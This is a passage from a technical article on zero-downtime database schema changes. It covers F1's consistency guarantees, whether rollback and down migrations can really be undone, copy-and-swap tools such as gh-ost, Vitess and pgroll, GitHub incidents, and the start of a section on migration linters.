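The theorem guarantees that stored data stays consistent, but not that every query works. Cockroach Labs' *Technical Advisory 96924* (2023) describes a failure when users dropped a column used by a partial index, which covers only the rows that meet some condition. Every read and write on the table failed while the column was delete-only, which could last several hours on a large table. This was probably because the database could no longer read the column to check the condition. The proof of Theorem 1 changes one element at a time and does not model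 such conditions. Cockroach Labs fixed the problem by making the database refuse such drops.

### What Google found in production

Rae and colleagues report hundreds of successful schema changes on the AdWords database. To measure the effect on users, they analysed about ten weeks of logs from roughly 1,500 servers in five datacentres. The logs covered 19 schema changes and included over 50 million user operations during the changes and over a billion at other times. About three quarters of the operations were queries.

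| Operation | Percentile | No schema change | During a schema change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 50th | 2.84 ms | 2.94 ms | +3.5% |
| Query | 90th | 79.82 ms | 74.23 ms | −7.0% |
| Query | 99th | 170.33 ms | 178.05 ms | +4.5% |
| Write | 50th | 107.16 ms | 179.26 ms | +67.3% |
| Write | 90th | 497.27 ms | 616.08 ms | +23.9% |
| Write | 99th | 965.69 ms | 1,076.69 ms | +11.5% |

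Queries took about as long as usual, but the median write took 72 milliseconds longer, an increase of two thirds. That delay would be hard to notice for an advertiser saving a change to a campaign, but it would considerably slow a program that makes thousands of writes in a row. Differences in traffic may explain part of the comparison, since it wasn't a controlled experiment. For example, the slower queries were 7% faster, which schema changes are unlikely to have caused. These figures measure only speed, so the evidence that F1 didn't corrupt data comes from the proof and the record of successful changes.

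While building the formal model, the team also found two subtle bugs in Google's production system, where the schema change process was already implemented. The paper doesn't describe the bugs or mention whether either damaged any data, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. But experienced database engineers had missed them until they tried to prove their own protocol correct. The team also learned from the model that F1 could safely support some kinds of schema change they hadn't yet implemented.

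Google may have changed its method since 2013. F1 later became part of Spanner, according to Jaffray, who doesn't know whether schema changes there still work this way.

### What carries over to application code

In an expand-and-contract migration on PostgreSQL, several versions of the program use one database schema, so the program instances correspond to F1's servers. F1's main rule still applies, so each version of the program needs to be compatible only with the versions immediately before and after it, as long as the team finishes one deployment before starting the next. In the name-splitting example, a program that reads only `name` never runs alongside one that has stopped writing it. The backfill waits for the last old instance to stop for the same reason that F1's backfill waits for the last server to reach the write-only state.

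The seven steps for splitting a name have no delete-only state. Deletions don't require one, because deleting a row in PostgreSQL removes the values in all its columns. (In F1, even an optional column needs this state, because F1 stores each column value as a separate key-value pair.) But when a team moves data to a new table, a deletion can miss the new copy. Suppose the team is moving phone numbers from `customers` to a new `contacts` table. During the rollout of dual writes, a new instance saves Ada in both tables, and an old instance then deletes her from `customers` only. Her phone number stays in `contacts`, just as the index entry did in F1. To prevent this, the team could first deploy a version that deletes from `contacts` but never inserts into it, or use a foreign key that makes the database delete dependent rows automatically.

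A delete-only version would also prevent the mismatch that arises in step 2 of the name-splitting example when an old instance changes only `name`. F1's delete-only servers remove an outdated index entry without writing a new one. An application can do much the same by emptying the new columns whenever it changes the old one:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET name = 'Ada King',
    first_name = NULL, last_name = NULL
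WHERE id = 42;
```

If every instance runs this version before the first dual write, no instance can leave outdated names in the new columns. This version leaves them empty, and the backfill then fills them from `name`. This approach requires one more deployment, which a trigger would avoid.

Other parts of the proof don't carry over. F1 can always compute an index entry from its row, but splitting a name takes judgement. A row with Juan Carlos's name split in the wrong place still satisfies all seven of F1's conditions. The proof also assumes that every server executes operations correctly. F1's servers derive their writes from the schema, while application developers write new dual-write code for each migration and can get it wrong.

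*Living in Parallel Realities* (2016) presents InVerDa, a system that automates more of this work. Developers describe a schema change in a special language whose operations all work in both directions. InVerDa then generates triggers and views (stored queries that programs can use like tables), so programs written for either version can work on the same data. Developers no longer have to write the dual writes by hand, but they still have to decide how to split a name.

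Application teams also lack F1's means of shutting out old versions. An F1 server that can't renew its lease shuts down, and Spanner blocks its late writes. PostgreSQL will accept a write from a forgotten script or a year-old mobile app as long as the columns it uses still exist. *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems* (2024) points out that a public web interface may have to support old versions for months or years. The team then has to make sure the newest version can safely run alongside every version still in use, which Rae and colleagues deliberately avoided having to do.

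Theorem 1 assumes that the backfill works correctly. *Extending DBLog-Based Incremental Snapshots to Handle Orphan Rows in CDC Pipelines* (2026) examines a similar kind of copying, in which rows are copied to another system while the originals keep changing. Its machine-checked proofs show that the method never writes a wrong value or deletes a live row, even if the copy starts out with missing, outdated or orphaned rows. The proofs assume, among other things, that each row's changes arrive in order and that the schema stays fixed during the copying. The proofs could therefore support a backfill that runs between two schema changes, but not the schema changes themselves.

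### Running the steps backwards

The definition of a consistency-preserving change is symmetric in the two schemas, so if the change from S₁ to S₂ is safe, the change from S₂ to S₁ is too (Claim 1 of the F1 paper). F1 therefore drops an index by going through the same states in reverse, from public to write-only to delete-only. A job then deletes the entries, and the index becomes absent. Cockroach Labs' *How online schema changes are possible in CockroachDB* (2023) describes adding an index as granting the abilities to delete, write and read, in that order, and dropping it as revoking them in the opposite order.

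Engineers who change their minds partway through a drop can go back through the same states without corrupting the database. From write-only they can return to public at once, because every server has kept the index up to date. Once they have reached delete-only, they need to backfill the index again before returning to public, because customers who signed up in the meantime have no index entries. For an index this takes only time, because the database can rebuild every entry from the rows.

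A dropped column has no such source. Rows inserted while the column is delete-only get no value for it, and the job that follows deletes the values in all the other rows. Claim 1 applies to the schema changes but not to that job. If engineers later add the column back as optional, the database will be consistent but the column will be empty.

Cockroach Labs' article says that users can revert a finished schema change "just as safely as you made it", which is true if "safely" means without corruption. But reverting the change may not restore lost data. According to *Online Schema Changes* in the company's manual, users can recover that data by querying the database as it was at an earlier time, but only until CockroachDB clears out the old values. After that, they need a backup.

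## Which steps can really be undone?

GitLab's `down` method for a dropped column restores the column but not its values. F1's symmetry also guarantees only this kind of structural reversal. Informational reversal, which restores the values too, is much harder and sometimes impossible.

The *DB Migration Change Guidelines* for OpenStack, an open-source system for running clouds, once required migrations to be "structurally reversible, but not necessarily data-preserving". Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, has a similar standard in its migration guide, *Active Record Migrations*. Running `up` and then `down` should leave the schema unchanged, but a migration can meet this standard and still delete every customer's phone number.

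Even the structure may come back incomplete. If a dropped column had an index, GitLab's `down` method has to recreate the index separately. Django's *Migration Operations*, the reference for another web framework, warns that removing a field on PostgreSQL also deletes any views that depend on it. Reversing the removal restores only the field, so someone has to recreate the views.

### When an exact inverse exists

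A migration can be treated as a function f that turns the complete state x of a database, meaning its schema and every row, into a new state f(x). An exact undo is a function g for which g(f(x)) = x for every x. No such g exists if f turns two different states a and b into the same state, because g would have to return both a and b for the same input.

Data in a dropped column can't be recovered from the resulting database alone. If two databases differ only in Ada Lovelace's phone number, `DROP COLUMN phone` makes them identical, so no script can use the result to work out which number she had. Renaming `phone` to `mobile` can be undone because the two databases still differ afterwards.

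A command that changes only data can also be impossible to undo. An example in the Rails guide sets the price of every product to "free", and its `down` method replaces "free" with the text "original_price", presumably as a placeholder. No single value could restore the original prices, because products that cost $10, products that cost $20 and products that were already free now all have the same price.

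Saving the removed values first makes the drop reversible:

```sql
CREATE TABLE saved_phones AS
  SELECT id, phone FROM customers;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
```

The two databases now differ after the drop, because `saved_phones` holds different numbers in each. To undo the drop, an engineer adds the column back and fills it from `saved_phones` by matching ids. This works only if no program is still writing to `phone`, since `saved_phones` would miss any number that changed between the copy and the drop.

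A drop is also reversible if the remaining columns contain the same information. In the name-splitting example, the comparison in step 4 tests one way to reverse the split, by joining the two parts. As long as it finds no mismatches, the team could drop `name` and rebuild it from the parts. In rare cases, the split can lose information. It turns both "Cher" and "Cher" followed by a stray space into the same pair of values, and the comparison would report the row with the space as a mismatch.

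Joining the new columns back into `name` loses more information, because different pairs can form the same full name. A team that does this and then drops the new columns loses every correction like Juan Carlos's.

Developers can sometimes make a change reversible by recording extra information. Rails can reverse a change to a column's default value only if the migration states both the old default and the new one. Fainberg (2015) complained in *SQL Schema Downgrades and Related Issues* that, because OpenStack supported downgrades, its developers couldn't collapse data types in the database without also storing hints for reversing the change.

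### What 72 hours of new data do to a rollback

When a team undoes a migration on a live service, it usually wants the old structure with the new data in it, because customers have signed up and changed their details since then. An exact inverse would return the database to its state before the migration and lose that data.

Suppose 1,200 customers join per hour, and the company stops its dual writes at cut-over, as soon as the program reads the new name columns. A minute later, about 20 rows have no value in `name`. After 72 hours there are 1,200 × 72 = 86,400 such rows, and `name` is out of date for every existing customer who has since changed their name. If the company went back to the old program, it would show all of these customers with a blank or outdated name.

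| Remedy | What happens to the 86,400 new customers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing `name` after the reads move | The old program can show their names at once | The team has to maintain the dual-write code, and `name` can't record where a name divides |
| Rename `name` and drop it later | The renamed column has no names for them | It preserves only values from before the dual writes stopped |
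| Save a copy of `name`, then drop it | The copy has no names for them | The same gap, and the team has to store the copy and eventually delete it |
| Restore a backup taken at cut-over | Their entire records disappear | All other changes from those 72 hours disappear too |
| Roll forward with a new migration | Their records stay, and the migration can fill `name` from the two parts | The fault lasts until the fix is ready |

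Of these remedies, only continued dual writes let the team go back without a repair. A trigger can make these writes, and some schema change tools keep an old table up to date after cut-over. Renaming and saved copies protect old values against a mistaken drop, but they don't supply missing new ones.

Additions also become more dangerous to reverse over time. Removing a column straight after adding it loses nothing, but once customers have filled it in, removing it deletes what they entered. Redgate's *Undo migrations*, a manual page for the migration tool Flyway, pairs a migration that creates a table called `car` with an undo script that drops it. If the script were run after a month in production, it would delete every car users had recorded.

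### Restoring a backup or rolling forward

Restoring a backup can recover a dropped column and its values, but it usually also returns the rest of the database to its earlier state, which is why Linear's engineers had to replay five hours of changes. When OpenStack operators discussed the same problem, Proulx (2015), in *SQL Schema Downgrades*, described rolling back a production upgrade by restoring a database dump, which worked because nothing new had happened since the upgrade.

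Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy* makes a similar distinction. Rolling back may be acceptable if the production database is still in its downtime window, since no new transactions have entered it. For a live database, Redgate generally recommends rolling forward. If a bad migration took the schema from version 3 to version 4, the team creates a version 5 with the same structure as version 3. This keeps a record of what happened, which matters for audits.

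Rolling forward recovers no more data than rolling back by script. Redgate suggests copying an existing undo script into the next migration, so the database runs the same SQL. If that script adds back a dropped column, the column is still empty. The advantage of rolling forward is that engineers write or edit the repair after seeing what went wrong, so they can keep the parts of the change that worked and the data that arrived in the meantime.

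Operators of busy services had already settled on this approach. Erdfelt, replying to Fainberg, reported that the hosting company Rackspace had never rolled back a deployment of its public cloud and had always rolled forward. Keating treated everything users did after the service came back online as part of a permanent record that operators could not lose, and reserved backups for disasters. But an operator with a broken service needs a fix quickly and may have to wait for someone else to write it. Walsh, at Rackspace, thought the bigger issue was operators' anxiety while they waited for a patch.

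In the thread *Backwards incompatible migration changes*, which includes Mathews (2013), OpenStack developers discussed whether every migration could save the data it removes. Joshua Hesketh proposed backup tables for obsolete data, named after the migration that created them, partly because an administrator might find out too late that the ordinary backups were corrupt or outdated. Robert Collins objected that this added a lot of complexity for a small use case. Mathews asked why anyone would trust a migration's own backup code if the migration was buggy enough to need it.

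Mathews's objection is strong against relying on saved copies alone, because a migration may fail before it makes its copy. The objection is weaker when the copy is a separate step that engineers can check before they drop the column. They can compare `saved_phones` with `customers` in one query, and restoring the column from `saved_phones` doesn't affect later orders and messages.

### GitLab keeps down migrations and OpenStack removed them

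GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* requires every migration to be reversible, because a downgrade should be possible after a bug or a security problem. Developers must add a comment describing how they tested reversibility. If a migration destroys information, they still have to write a `down` method that does nothing, with a comment explaining why the changes can't be reversed. GitLab calls such migrations inherently risky and asks for extra preparation before review.

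However, GitLab rolls forward to repair its own production service rather than using these methods. It advises organisations that run their own copy of GitLab to restore the backup they made before the upgrade. `down` is mainly for developers, who need to move their local database back and forth as they switch between code branches. The rule therefore does little to help in the emergencies that GitLab gives as the reason for it.

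OpenStack took the opposite approach. Fainberg started the debate on January 29, 2015, by pointing out that the project's tests checked whether an upgrade followed by a downgrade produced the same schema, but didn't clearly address the data. Fainberg suspected that OpenStack supported downgrades mostly out of habit, and that offering them led people to expect them to work. Taylor agreed that giving operators downgrade scripts would imply that the scripts worked, which they probably wouldn't with real data. Fischer, writing on the operators' list, assumed that downgrades were poorly tested and rarely used, and had never tested one when planning an upgrade.

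Bayer, the creator of the migration tool Alembic, raised the main objection. Bayer accepted that downgrades were typically impossible for a series of real migrations that changed data, and supported denying them to the people who deploy OpenStack. But Bayer opposed removing downgrades from the scripts altogether, because simple ones were handy for testing a few migrations locally. Bobrov answered that a developer could instead build a fresh database up to the earlier version and load test data, and Young thought the downgrade scripts weren't worth maintaining.

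Fainberg announced a formal proposal on February 8. The resulting specification, OpenStack's *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations*, calls downgrades unsafe because data changes are hard to reverse, testing is minimal and nobody has asked for support. It requires migration tools to reject any move to a lower schema version and project teams to reject new downgrade functions. Removing the existing functions took longer. McCasland (2016), in *SQL schema downgrades are no longer supported*, deleted them from Trove, OpenStack's database service, in October 2016.

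Neither policy relies on down migrations in production, so the two differ less there than on paper. Bayer's compromise seems better than either. A local `down` is useful to developers, and Bobrov's alternative is slower for someone who switches branches several times a day. But Taylor's worry applies to GitLab, which ships its migrations to hundreds of thousands of organisations. An administrator who finds a `down` method during an outage may not know that GitLab recommends a backup instead.

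### How migration tools handle a step with no inverse

| Tool | What it provides for reversal | What developers can do when there is no inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Rails | Reverses many structural changes automatically | Raise an `IrreversibleMigration` error in `down`, which stops the reversal with a message |
| Django | Reverses many structural changes automatically | Leave out the reverse code for custom SQL or Python, so that Django won't go back past that step |
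| Alembic | Creates an empty `downgrade` function for developers to fill in | Raise an error in `downgrade` |
| Flyway | Runs an undo script if the team has written one | Write no undo script |

A rollback method that raises an error is safer than an empty one. Alembic's *Tutorial* says that developers need `downgrade` only if they want to be able to go back, "though it's probably a good idea". If they forget to fill it in, it runs without an error and changes nothing, but Alembic then treats the database as being at the earlier version. Django developers can deliberately make a custom step reversible in this way with `noop`, and GitLab's empty `down` methods have the same effect.

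An empty `down` method is reasonable for some steps. Reversing the backfill of `first_name` and `last_name` needs no work if the next `down` method drops both columns anyway. After a deletion, though, an empty method reverts the version number without restoring the data, so anyone who checks only that number will miss the loss. Django's automatic reversal can hide the loss too, because Django counts the removal of a field as reversible if the field can be empty or has a default value, "apart from any data loss, which is irreversible".

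Alembic's *Cookbook* has a template that puts schema changes and data changes in separate functions, each with its own downgrade. The data functions run only if the operator passes an extra option. This separation makes it easy for a reviewer to see that a migration has a schema downgrade but no data downgrade, though it doesn't recover lost data.

### The case that down migrations mislead

Atlas (2024), a company that makes a migration tool, argues that teams should avoid pre-written down files altogether. The writer had worked on projects with thousands of them and never applied one in a real environment. The company interviewed many engineers and found only one team that routinely used down files in production, and that team wasn't happy with them. Atlas was promoting its own alternative and doesn't say how many people it interviewed, but GitLab's and Rackspace's practice is consistent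 with these accounts.

Atlas's best argument is about migrations that fail halfway. Suppose a migration is meant to add two columns but stops after the first. A down file written in advance will try to drop both and fail because one doesn't exist. PostgreSQL largely avoids this by running the migration in a transaction, but MySQL can't undo structural changes that way. Redgate gives the same warning about Flyway, whose undo scripts assume that the whole migration succeeded.

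Automated deployment can also leave a team without the down file it needs. To go back to an earlier release, the team normally deploys the package it built for that release. That package doesn't contain the down file, because developers wrote it later, together with the migration it reverses.

Atlas's `migrate down` command instead plans the reversal from the database's current state. Before dropping a table or column, it checks that it is empty. This is a sound use of the inverse condition, since dropping an empty column loses no values. But the check covers only what the reversal would delete. In one of Atlas's examples, the original migration dropped a column called `account_name`, and the reversal adds it back. The original migration deleted the values, so the column comes back empty even though every check passes.

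Prisma's approach to rollbacks has changed between versions. For version 7, Prisma's *Generating down migrations* explains how to create a down file that reverses the schema changes. According to *Rollbacks and recovery*, the current version has no down files and no command to run them, and a rollback is another migration. The planning command prompts for confirmation before it writes a migration that drops a column. The command that applies the migration doesn't prompt again, so Prisma tells users to read the plan and copy any data they need before applying the migration.

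### How expand and contract changes the problem

When the CERN engineer Bell asked how OpenStack could upgrade without stopping the service, Keating answered with expand and contract, in which an administrator could drop the old tables later as a separate action. A team that finds a fault before the contract phase can usually go back to the old program without running a down migration. The new columns stay in place, along with any data customers have put in them.

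The method also separates the irreversible step from the rest and delays it, so the team has time to collect evidence first. The team is then much more likely to find a mistake in the split while `name` still exists.

Rolling back becomes harder even before the team drops `name`, however. Once dual writes stop in step 6, each new customer adds a row that the team would have to repair before returning to `name`. The team can make that repair by rebuilding the full name from its two parts. It could not recover the original data if the new structure had replaced detailed values with a summary, so the team should require separate evidence before ending dual writes.

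Dropping a column that holds the only copy of its values can't be undone, no matter how many steps come before it. The team can delay the loss by keeping the column or saving a copy, but either one takes up storage and may contain personal data that the company eventually has to delete. So Hesketh's proposal for backup tables included a way to expire them.

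## How do online schema change tools copy, switch and go back?

An online schema change tool restructures a live table by building an altered copy beside it and then giving the copy the original's name. Engineers wrote most of these tools for MySQL, another widely used open-source database, where adding a column or an index could block the table until the change finished. The tools keep the two tables in sync, which application teams otherwise do with dual writes and backfills. Several can also switch back to the old table after the swap and keep most of the data customers have entered since.

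### Copy the table, then swap the names

Suppose the `customers` table is on MySQL and its `last_name` column holds up to 32 characters. The company wants to allow 64. According to the README of GitHub's *gh-ost*, a tool that GitHub wrote for its own databases, all such tools follow the same pattern:

1. Create an empty table, `customers_new`, with the same structure as `customers`.
2. Lengthen `last_name` in the new table, which is quick because the table has no rows.
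3. Copy the existing rows in chunks, and meanwhile repeat every change to `customers` in the new table.
4. Once the tables match, swap their names.

```sql
RENAME TABLE customers TO customers_old,
             customers_new TO customers;
```

MySQL carries out both renames as one operation, so a table named `customers` always exists. No program reads the new table before the swap, so until then engineers can abandon the change by deleting the new table.

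The copying has to leave the database enough capacity to serve customers. The manual for Percona's *pt-online-schema-change*, an older tool, describes chunks that start at 1,000 rows and then grow or shrink so that each takes half a second. By default the tool pauses when more than 25 database threads are busy and gives up above 50. It also pauses if any replica falls more than a second behind. (Replicas are copies of the database on other servers, which often handle much of the reading.)

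### A customer changes her name during the copy

When a tool copies old rows and repeats new changes at the same time, an old value can arrive last and overwrite a newer one. In *Behind the scenes*, Guevara and Noach explain how PlanetScale prevents this with Vitess, the open-source system underlying its service, which runs MySQL across many servers. Vitess relies on MySQL's binary log, or replication log, which lists every committed change in order. Replicas replay this log to stay current.

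Suppose the tool is copying customers 1 to 5,000 when Ada Byron, customer 42, changes her surname to Lovelace. The log positions in this example are simplified.

| Log position | What happens | Ada in `customers` | Ada in `customers_new` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | The tool takes a snapshot of the table and starts copying from it | Byron | No row yet |
| 1003 | Ada changes her surname | Lovelace | No row yet |
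| 1005 | The tool finishes the chunk, using the snapshot | Lovelace | Byron |
| 1005 | The tool reads the log from position 1001 and applies Ada's change | Lovelace | Lovelace |

The copy is out of date when it arrives, but the tool has the exact log position at which it was taken and replays all later changes to those rows. If customer 9,000 also changes her name at position 1002, the tool skips that entry because it hasn't copied her row yet, and the snapshot for her chunk will already contain the new name. The tool alternates between copying and catching up until it reaches the end of the table.

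Percona's tool gets the same result with triggers, which it creates before it starts copying, just as dual writes have to start before a backfill. If the copy reaches Ada's row before her update, the trigger later replaces "Byron" with "Lovelace" in the new table. If her update comes first, the trigger puts "Lovelace" there, and the copy skips her row because it uses `INSERT IGNORE`, which passes over rows it can't insert. The copy also locks the rows it reads, so an update can't change them before the copy writes them to the new table.

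`INSERT IGNORE` also skips rows that break a new rule. In Percona's example, an engineer adds a unique index to a column where two rows contain empty text, and the copy keeps one row and silently loses the other. The tool therefore refuses to add unique indexes unless an engineer turns the check off. Even if an engineer looks for duplicates beforehand, a customer can create one during the copy. GitHub's *Releases* lists a newer gh-ost option that stops the migration if the database issues an unexpected warning, which catches this kind of loss.

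### Triggers or the replication log

A trigger runs inside the transaction that set it off, so each customer's write has to wait for a second write to the new table. GitHub's 2016 post announcing its own tool, *gh-ost*, reported that competition for locks between these writes had at times made a table, or even the whole database, inaccessible. Removing the triggers at the end of a migration could stall a busy table for up to a minute.

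Triggers also prevent a real pause. The tool can stop copying old rows, but it must leave the triggers running, or the new table will miss every later change. GitHub saw busy servers go down under the load of the triggers while copying was paused.

gh-ost reads changes from the replication log instead and writes them to the new table over a single connection. It can therefore stop both kinds of work and continue later from the same place in the log. Operators can pause it by creating a file or sending a command, and can change its speed without starting again. The ability to pause mattered on May 4, 2026, when a migration overloaded GitHub's database at peak traffic. GitHub reported that services recovered shortly after engineers paused the migration. But they first had to identify it as the cause, and it took about 33 minutes to bring the disruption under control. GitHub now plans to have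 migrations pause automatically when the database comes under strain.

Slowing writes to protect replicas can also cause problems. On May 7, a large migration at GitHub caused several replicas that weren't serving users to fall behind. GitHub's safeguards responded by slowing writes to the whole database cluster, and for about two hours some Copilot agent sessions started late or not at all.

Because gh-ost uses the log, it can also rehearse a migration on a replica. It copies the table there, stops replication, then swaps the tables and swaps them back, leaving both in place to compare. GitHub continuously runs this test on every production table, using a migration that doesn't really change the structure, so the two tables should be identical. It checks this by comparing checksums of all the data. The tests are good evidence that gh-ost copies rows correctly, but they can't show whether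 a particular change is wise.

### Choosing the moment of the swap

A copy that takes a day may finish at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody is watching. gh-ost can postpone the swap for as long as a chosen file exists. It keeps the new table up to date until the team is ready to swap and deletes the file.

PlanetScale offers the same control through a button. Noach explains in *Gated Deployments* that users asked for it because they had only 30 minutes to revert after the swap, and those minutes could pass while they slept. With a gated deployment, the 30 minutes begin when someone presses the button, and the team can cancel at any point before the change completes. A team can lose this control by running a tool through another product. For example, Bytebase, which manages database changes for companies, runs gh-ost as a single task with no manual step before the swap.

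The swap is harder for tools that read a log. Because they apply changes with a delay, they have to block writes, catch up to the end of the log and then rename the tables. However, MySQL doesn't let a connection rename a table that it has locked. Facebook's early tool got around this by moving the old table away and then renaming the new one. Between the two steps, no table had the original name, so queries failed. Vitess (2022) also raises the possibility of the tool crashing at that point.

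gh-ost uses two connections, as GitHub's *cut over* explains. One locks the table while the other requests both renames at once, and an extra "sentry" table holds the request back until gh-ost has caught up. Customers' queries wait during this time. If the swap takes too long, gh-ost gives up and tries again later, and the waiting queries continue on the original table.

Even a successful swap can slow the service down. MySQL chooses how to run a query partly from statistics about the table, and a new table may have none for about ten seconds. Percona warns that queries may then read the whole table instead of using an index, which can cause an outage on a busy server. Its tool normally gathers the statistics before swapping.

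### The rename that took GitHub down

On November 27, 2021, a migration of a large MySQL table at GitHub reached its final step, the rename. A large share of the replicas that answered read queries deadlocked, meaning that operations inside each one were waiting for each other and couldn't continue. Those replicas crashed and went into recovery, and the healthy replicas couldn't handle the traffic that moved to them. The incident disrupted pull requests, the API and many other services for 2 hours and 50 minutes.

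Engineers brought in spare replicas from internal work, but these weren't enough. Some of the broken replicas recovered, took traffic and crashed again. GitHub then put data integrity ahead of availability by keeping traffic away from the broken replicas until they had processed the rename. Writes worked throughout, and GitHub found no corrupted data. It paused all schema migrations while it investigated.

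The tool was presumably gh-ost, though GitHub's report doesn't name it. A GitHub design note helps explain why gh-ost's safeguards would not have helped. The lock and the time limit apply only on the primary, the server that accepts writes. Replicas receive only the rename in their log, and each has to carry it out while serving its own queries. By then it is too late to abort. Swapping the tables back would have sent another rename to the same struggling replicas. The rehearsals probably would not have revealed the problem either, because GitHub ran them on replicas without traffic.

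### Going back after the swap

The old table still contains every row as it was at the moment of the swap. It can be used to go back only if something applies later changes to it.

By default, Percona's tool deletes the old table right after the swap. Engineers can set it to keep the table and to create triggers in the opposite direction, so that each write to the new table also reaches the old one. They can then swap the names back for as long as they keep the old table and the triggers, but the triggers add work to every write.

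Vitess uses the log again to revert a migration. It records the log position at the swap, and when someone requests a revert, it applies all later changes to the old table and swaps the tables again. It doesn't have to copy the table again, so a revert is much faster than the original migration. According to Vitess' *Revertible migrations*, users can revert a migration for 24 hours, and only if it is the latest successful one on its table. A revert counts as a migration, so users can revert it too. Vitess can also restore a dropped table, because its `DROP TABLE` at first only renames the table.

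PlanetScale keeps the old table up to date in the background from the swap onward, so reverting takes little more than swapping the tables back. Users have 30 minutes to do this, according to PlanetScale's *Deploy requests*. They can also make some changes, such as dropping a column, with MySQL's faster "instant" method, but they can't revert those because the method creates no second table.

gh-ost gained a similar feature more recently. meiji163 (2025), in *Revertible Migration*, tested it on a table of 5 million rows by dropping an index under a load of about 3,000 queries per second. The revert began 60 seconds after the swap, by which time the old table was some 180,000 queries behind. When it finished, the checksums of the two tables matched. The test shows that the catching up works, but dropping an index is the easiest case because it removes no data.

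GitHub labelled gh-ost's revert feature experimental when releasing it in 2026. GitHub's *Reverting Migrations* sets no time limit for going back, but the old table, the log since the swap and gh-ost's record of the log position must all still exist. gh-ost keeps that record only if the team asked for it when starting the migration. A later release fixed a bug that could lose data when gh-ost resumed an interrupted copy, which suggests testing these recovery features before relying on them.

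#### When the new data doesn't fit

A revert has to put new rows into the old structure, and it fails if they don't fit. Suppose a company lengthens `last_name` from 32 characters to accept longer surnames. If a customer with a 40-character surname signs up an hour later, a revert will fail because the old table can't hold the name. According to Vitess, a number too large for the old column causes the same problem, and the tool can't determine in advance whether a revert will succeed.

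Dropping a required column is worse. If the company used one of these tools to drop `name` while it was still required and had no default, the old table could not accept any customer who signed up afterwards. The company gets 1,200 sign-ups an hour, or one every three seconds, so a revert would become impossible almost at once.

If the team first lets `name` be empty, the revert works but leaves it blank for new customers. That affects about 600 customers after PlanetScale's 30 minutes and 28,800 after Vitess's 24 hours. Guevara and Noach's example leaves the same gap, which they suggest cleaning up afterwards. Vitess's "lossless" reverts keep only data the old structure can hold, so they leave out anything entered in an added column.

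The time limits are also short. Half an hour is long enough to notice that the site is down, but neither limit is long enough to notice a fault that shows up only in a monthly report.

### Two versions of the schema at once

pgroll, an open-source tool for PostgreSQL from the company Xata, doesn't copy the whole table. It automates expand and contract within the existing one and gives old and new programs separate views of it.

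Take the blog that replaces `published` with `status`. When the team starts the migration, pgroll adds a column for the new values and fills it from the old one. It also creates triggers that carry each later write across in either direction, using conversion rules that the developer supplies. Old programs use a set of views in which the table still has `published`, while new programs see `status`. Xata's *pgroll* has each program choose its version with one setting when it connects:

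```sql
SET search_path TO 'public_add_status';
```

The switch can therefore happen one program instance at a time, during an ordinary rolling deployment. If the new version causes problems while the migration is still open, the team can return its programs to the old views and run `pgroll rollback`, which removes the new views and columns. To finish the migration instead, the team runs `pgroll complete`, which removes the old version and the columns no longer needed. This is the contract phase, and rollback is available only before it, according to a guide from Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting company.

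Rolling back can lose data, although Xata's *Zero-downtime, reversible* promises rollback with "no data loss". The yes-or-no column `published` can't store the four values of `status`, so a rollback loses some of what authors recorded. pgroll also lets developers run their own SQL for changes its built-in operations don't cover. Xata's *pgroll v0.6.0* warns that this SQL runs directly on the real tables, without an old and a new version side by side.

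| Tool | Before cut-over | During cut-over | After cut-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| pt-online-schema-change | Stop, then delete the new table and the triggers | The rename normally happens completely or not at all | No way back by default; with reverse triggers, for as long as the team keeps the old table |
| gh-ost | Stop and delete the new table | If the swap times out, queries continue on the original table | Revert while the old table, the log and the recorded position survive |
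| Vitess | Cancel the migration | Writes wait for the swap | Revert the latest migration on a table for 24 hours |
| PlanetScale | Cancel the deployment | Writes wait for the swap | Revert for 30 minutes, except after instant changes |
| pgroll | Roll back | Move program instances back to the old version | Roll back until the team completes the migration |

### Disk space and foreign keys

Copying a table takes roughly as much extra disk space as the table itself, so a 200 GB table needs about 200 GB more until the team deletes the old version. The longer the team keeps the old version so it can revert, the longer it uses the extra space. Percona's tool can put the new table on a different disk partition if the current one is too full. pgroll needs less extra space because it duplicates only the columns that change.

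Foreign keys cause more trouble. Suppose an `orders` table has a foreign key to `customers`. When the tool renames `customers` to `customers_old`, MySQL keeps the foreign key pointing to the renamed table. A customer who signs up after the swap exists only in the new table, so MySQL would reject her first order. *Things that don’t work well with MySQL’s FOREIGN KEY implementation* describes this problem as inherent to every tool that uses a second table.

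Percona's tool will not alter a table with such references until the engineer chooses how to handle them. The preferred way is to rebuild the foreign key on `orders`, which can block that table for a long time if it is large. The faster way is to delete `customers` and then rename the new table. For a moment the table doesn't exist, and if the rename fails, the original is already gone. This removes the method's main safety feature, so it is hard to justify for important data.

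PlanetScale supports foreign keys but checks them less strictly than MySQL does. When a team adds one, PlanetScale doesn't check the existing rows, so an order that refers to a missing customer stays in the table. Reverting the removal of a foreign key can also leave such orders in the table, because nothing enforced the key while it was gone.

### A perfect copy can still break the programs

Guevara and Noach begin with a team that drops a column from a live table, refreshes the application and finds it down. The application fails because it still queries that column, even though the tool copied every row, applied every update and swapped the tables without an error.

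Copy-and-swap tools avoid long locks, but they don't make an incompatible change compatible, because the new structure still replaces the old one for every program at once, just as with a plain `ALTER TABLE`. A team that wants to replace `name` with two columns should therefore run the tool twice, first to add the new columns and then to drop `name` after every program has switched to them. pgroll avoids part of this work by giving each program the structure it was written for, but the team still has to find out when the last old program has stopped running.

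Sometimes the dependency is in another part of the database. GitHub had widened the key of a table used for pull request comments from 32 to 64 bits so that it wouldn't run out of ids, but the column in Vitess's lookup table for those ids was still 32-bit. On May 6, 2026, the ids passed the 32-bit limit, and for almost four hours nearly every attempt to start a new review thread failed. Engineers fixed the problem by changing the lookup table on every server that held part of it. GitHub is extending its monitoring to warn when such tables approach their limits.

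## How do linters and release rules keep the steps apart?

A migration linter reads a migration before it runs and flags dangerous operations. Linters work well against long locks, because an engineer can usually avoid those by writing different commands. They are much weaker against premature removal, because `DROP COLUMN name` looks the same whether or not programs still use the column. Some teams also have release rules, which exist mainly to deal with this problem and force the addition and the removal into separate releases.

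### How a linter checks a migration

Squawk, an open-source linter for PostgreSQL, parses a file of SQL into a syntax tree, which records what each command does and what it acts on. Each rule then searches the tree for one pattern. For example, Squawk warns about a command like this:

```sql
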